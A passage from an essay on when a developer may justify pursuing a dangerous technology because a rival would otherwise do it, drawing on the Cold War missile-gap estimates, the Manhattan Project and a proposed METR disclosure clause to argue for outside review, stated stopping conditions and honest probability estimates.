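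Outsiders who gain nothing from a high estimate should then check it. METR's proposed escape clause, which required a developer to tell its board and the government when it relied on this argument, would at least have given outsiders something to check. The CIA economists who counted tail numbers show how useful such people can be. But soon afterwards the CIA accepted the forecast of 500 missiles because it shared the Air Force's view of what the Soviets wanted. Outsiders need to question the rival's supposed aims as well as its capabilities, and they should include people who doubt that the rival wants to race.

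Lastly, the actor should say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and who will look for that evidence. The Manhattan Project had no such rule about the German bomb. A written rule would also help outsiders judge whether the actor is really motivated by the rival, as Gardner thought this kind of justification requires.

A defender of the replacement argument can fairly reply that these tests are biased against going ahead. A secretive rival will never supply proof of its plans, so an actor that waits for certainty will always refuse, even when refusing increases the risk. If the risk is 4 percent when the actor goes ahead and 5 percent when a rival does, and *q* is 90 percent, refusing adds half a percentage point of risk, or 40 million expected deaths. Rivals do sometimes succeed earlier than expected, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb.

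American intelligence analysts went further, according to the CIA, and leaned towards the worst plausible case. They thought that underestimating an enemy could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only lead to unnecessary precautions. But when the precaution could itself kill everyone, an overestimate can be just as deadly. In the same example, an actor that goes ahead because it believes *q* is 90 percent, when it is really 70, adds half a point of risk, as much as an actor making the opposite mistake would fail to remove.

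So the tests should require an honest estimate, not certainty, and they should apply equally to people who say that the rival will hold back. Uncertainty about *q* doesn't in itself favour either side. Someone who thinks that 70 and 90 percent are equally likely should use 80. But the prospect of better evidence can favour waiting. In 1957 nobody in Washington could say how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, and four years later satellite evidence had largely settled the question. An actor has good reason to wait if it expects to learn as much that soon and its rival is unlikely to move first.
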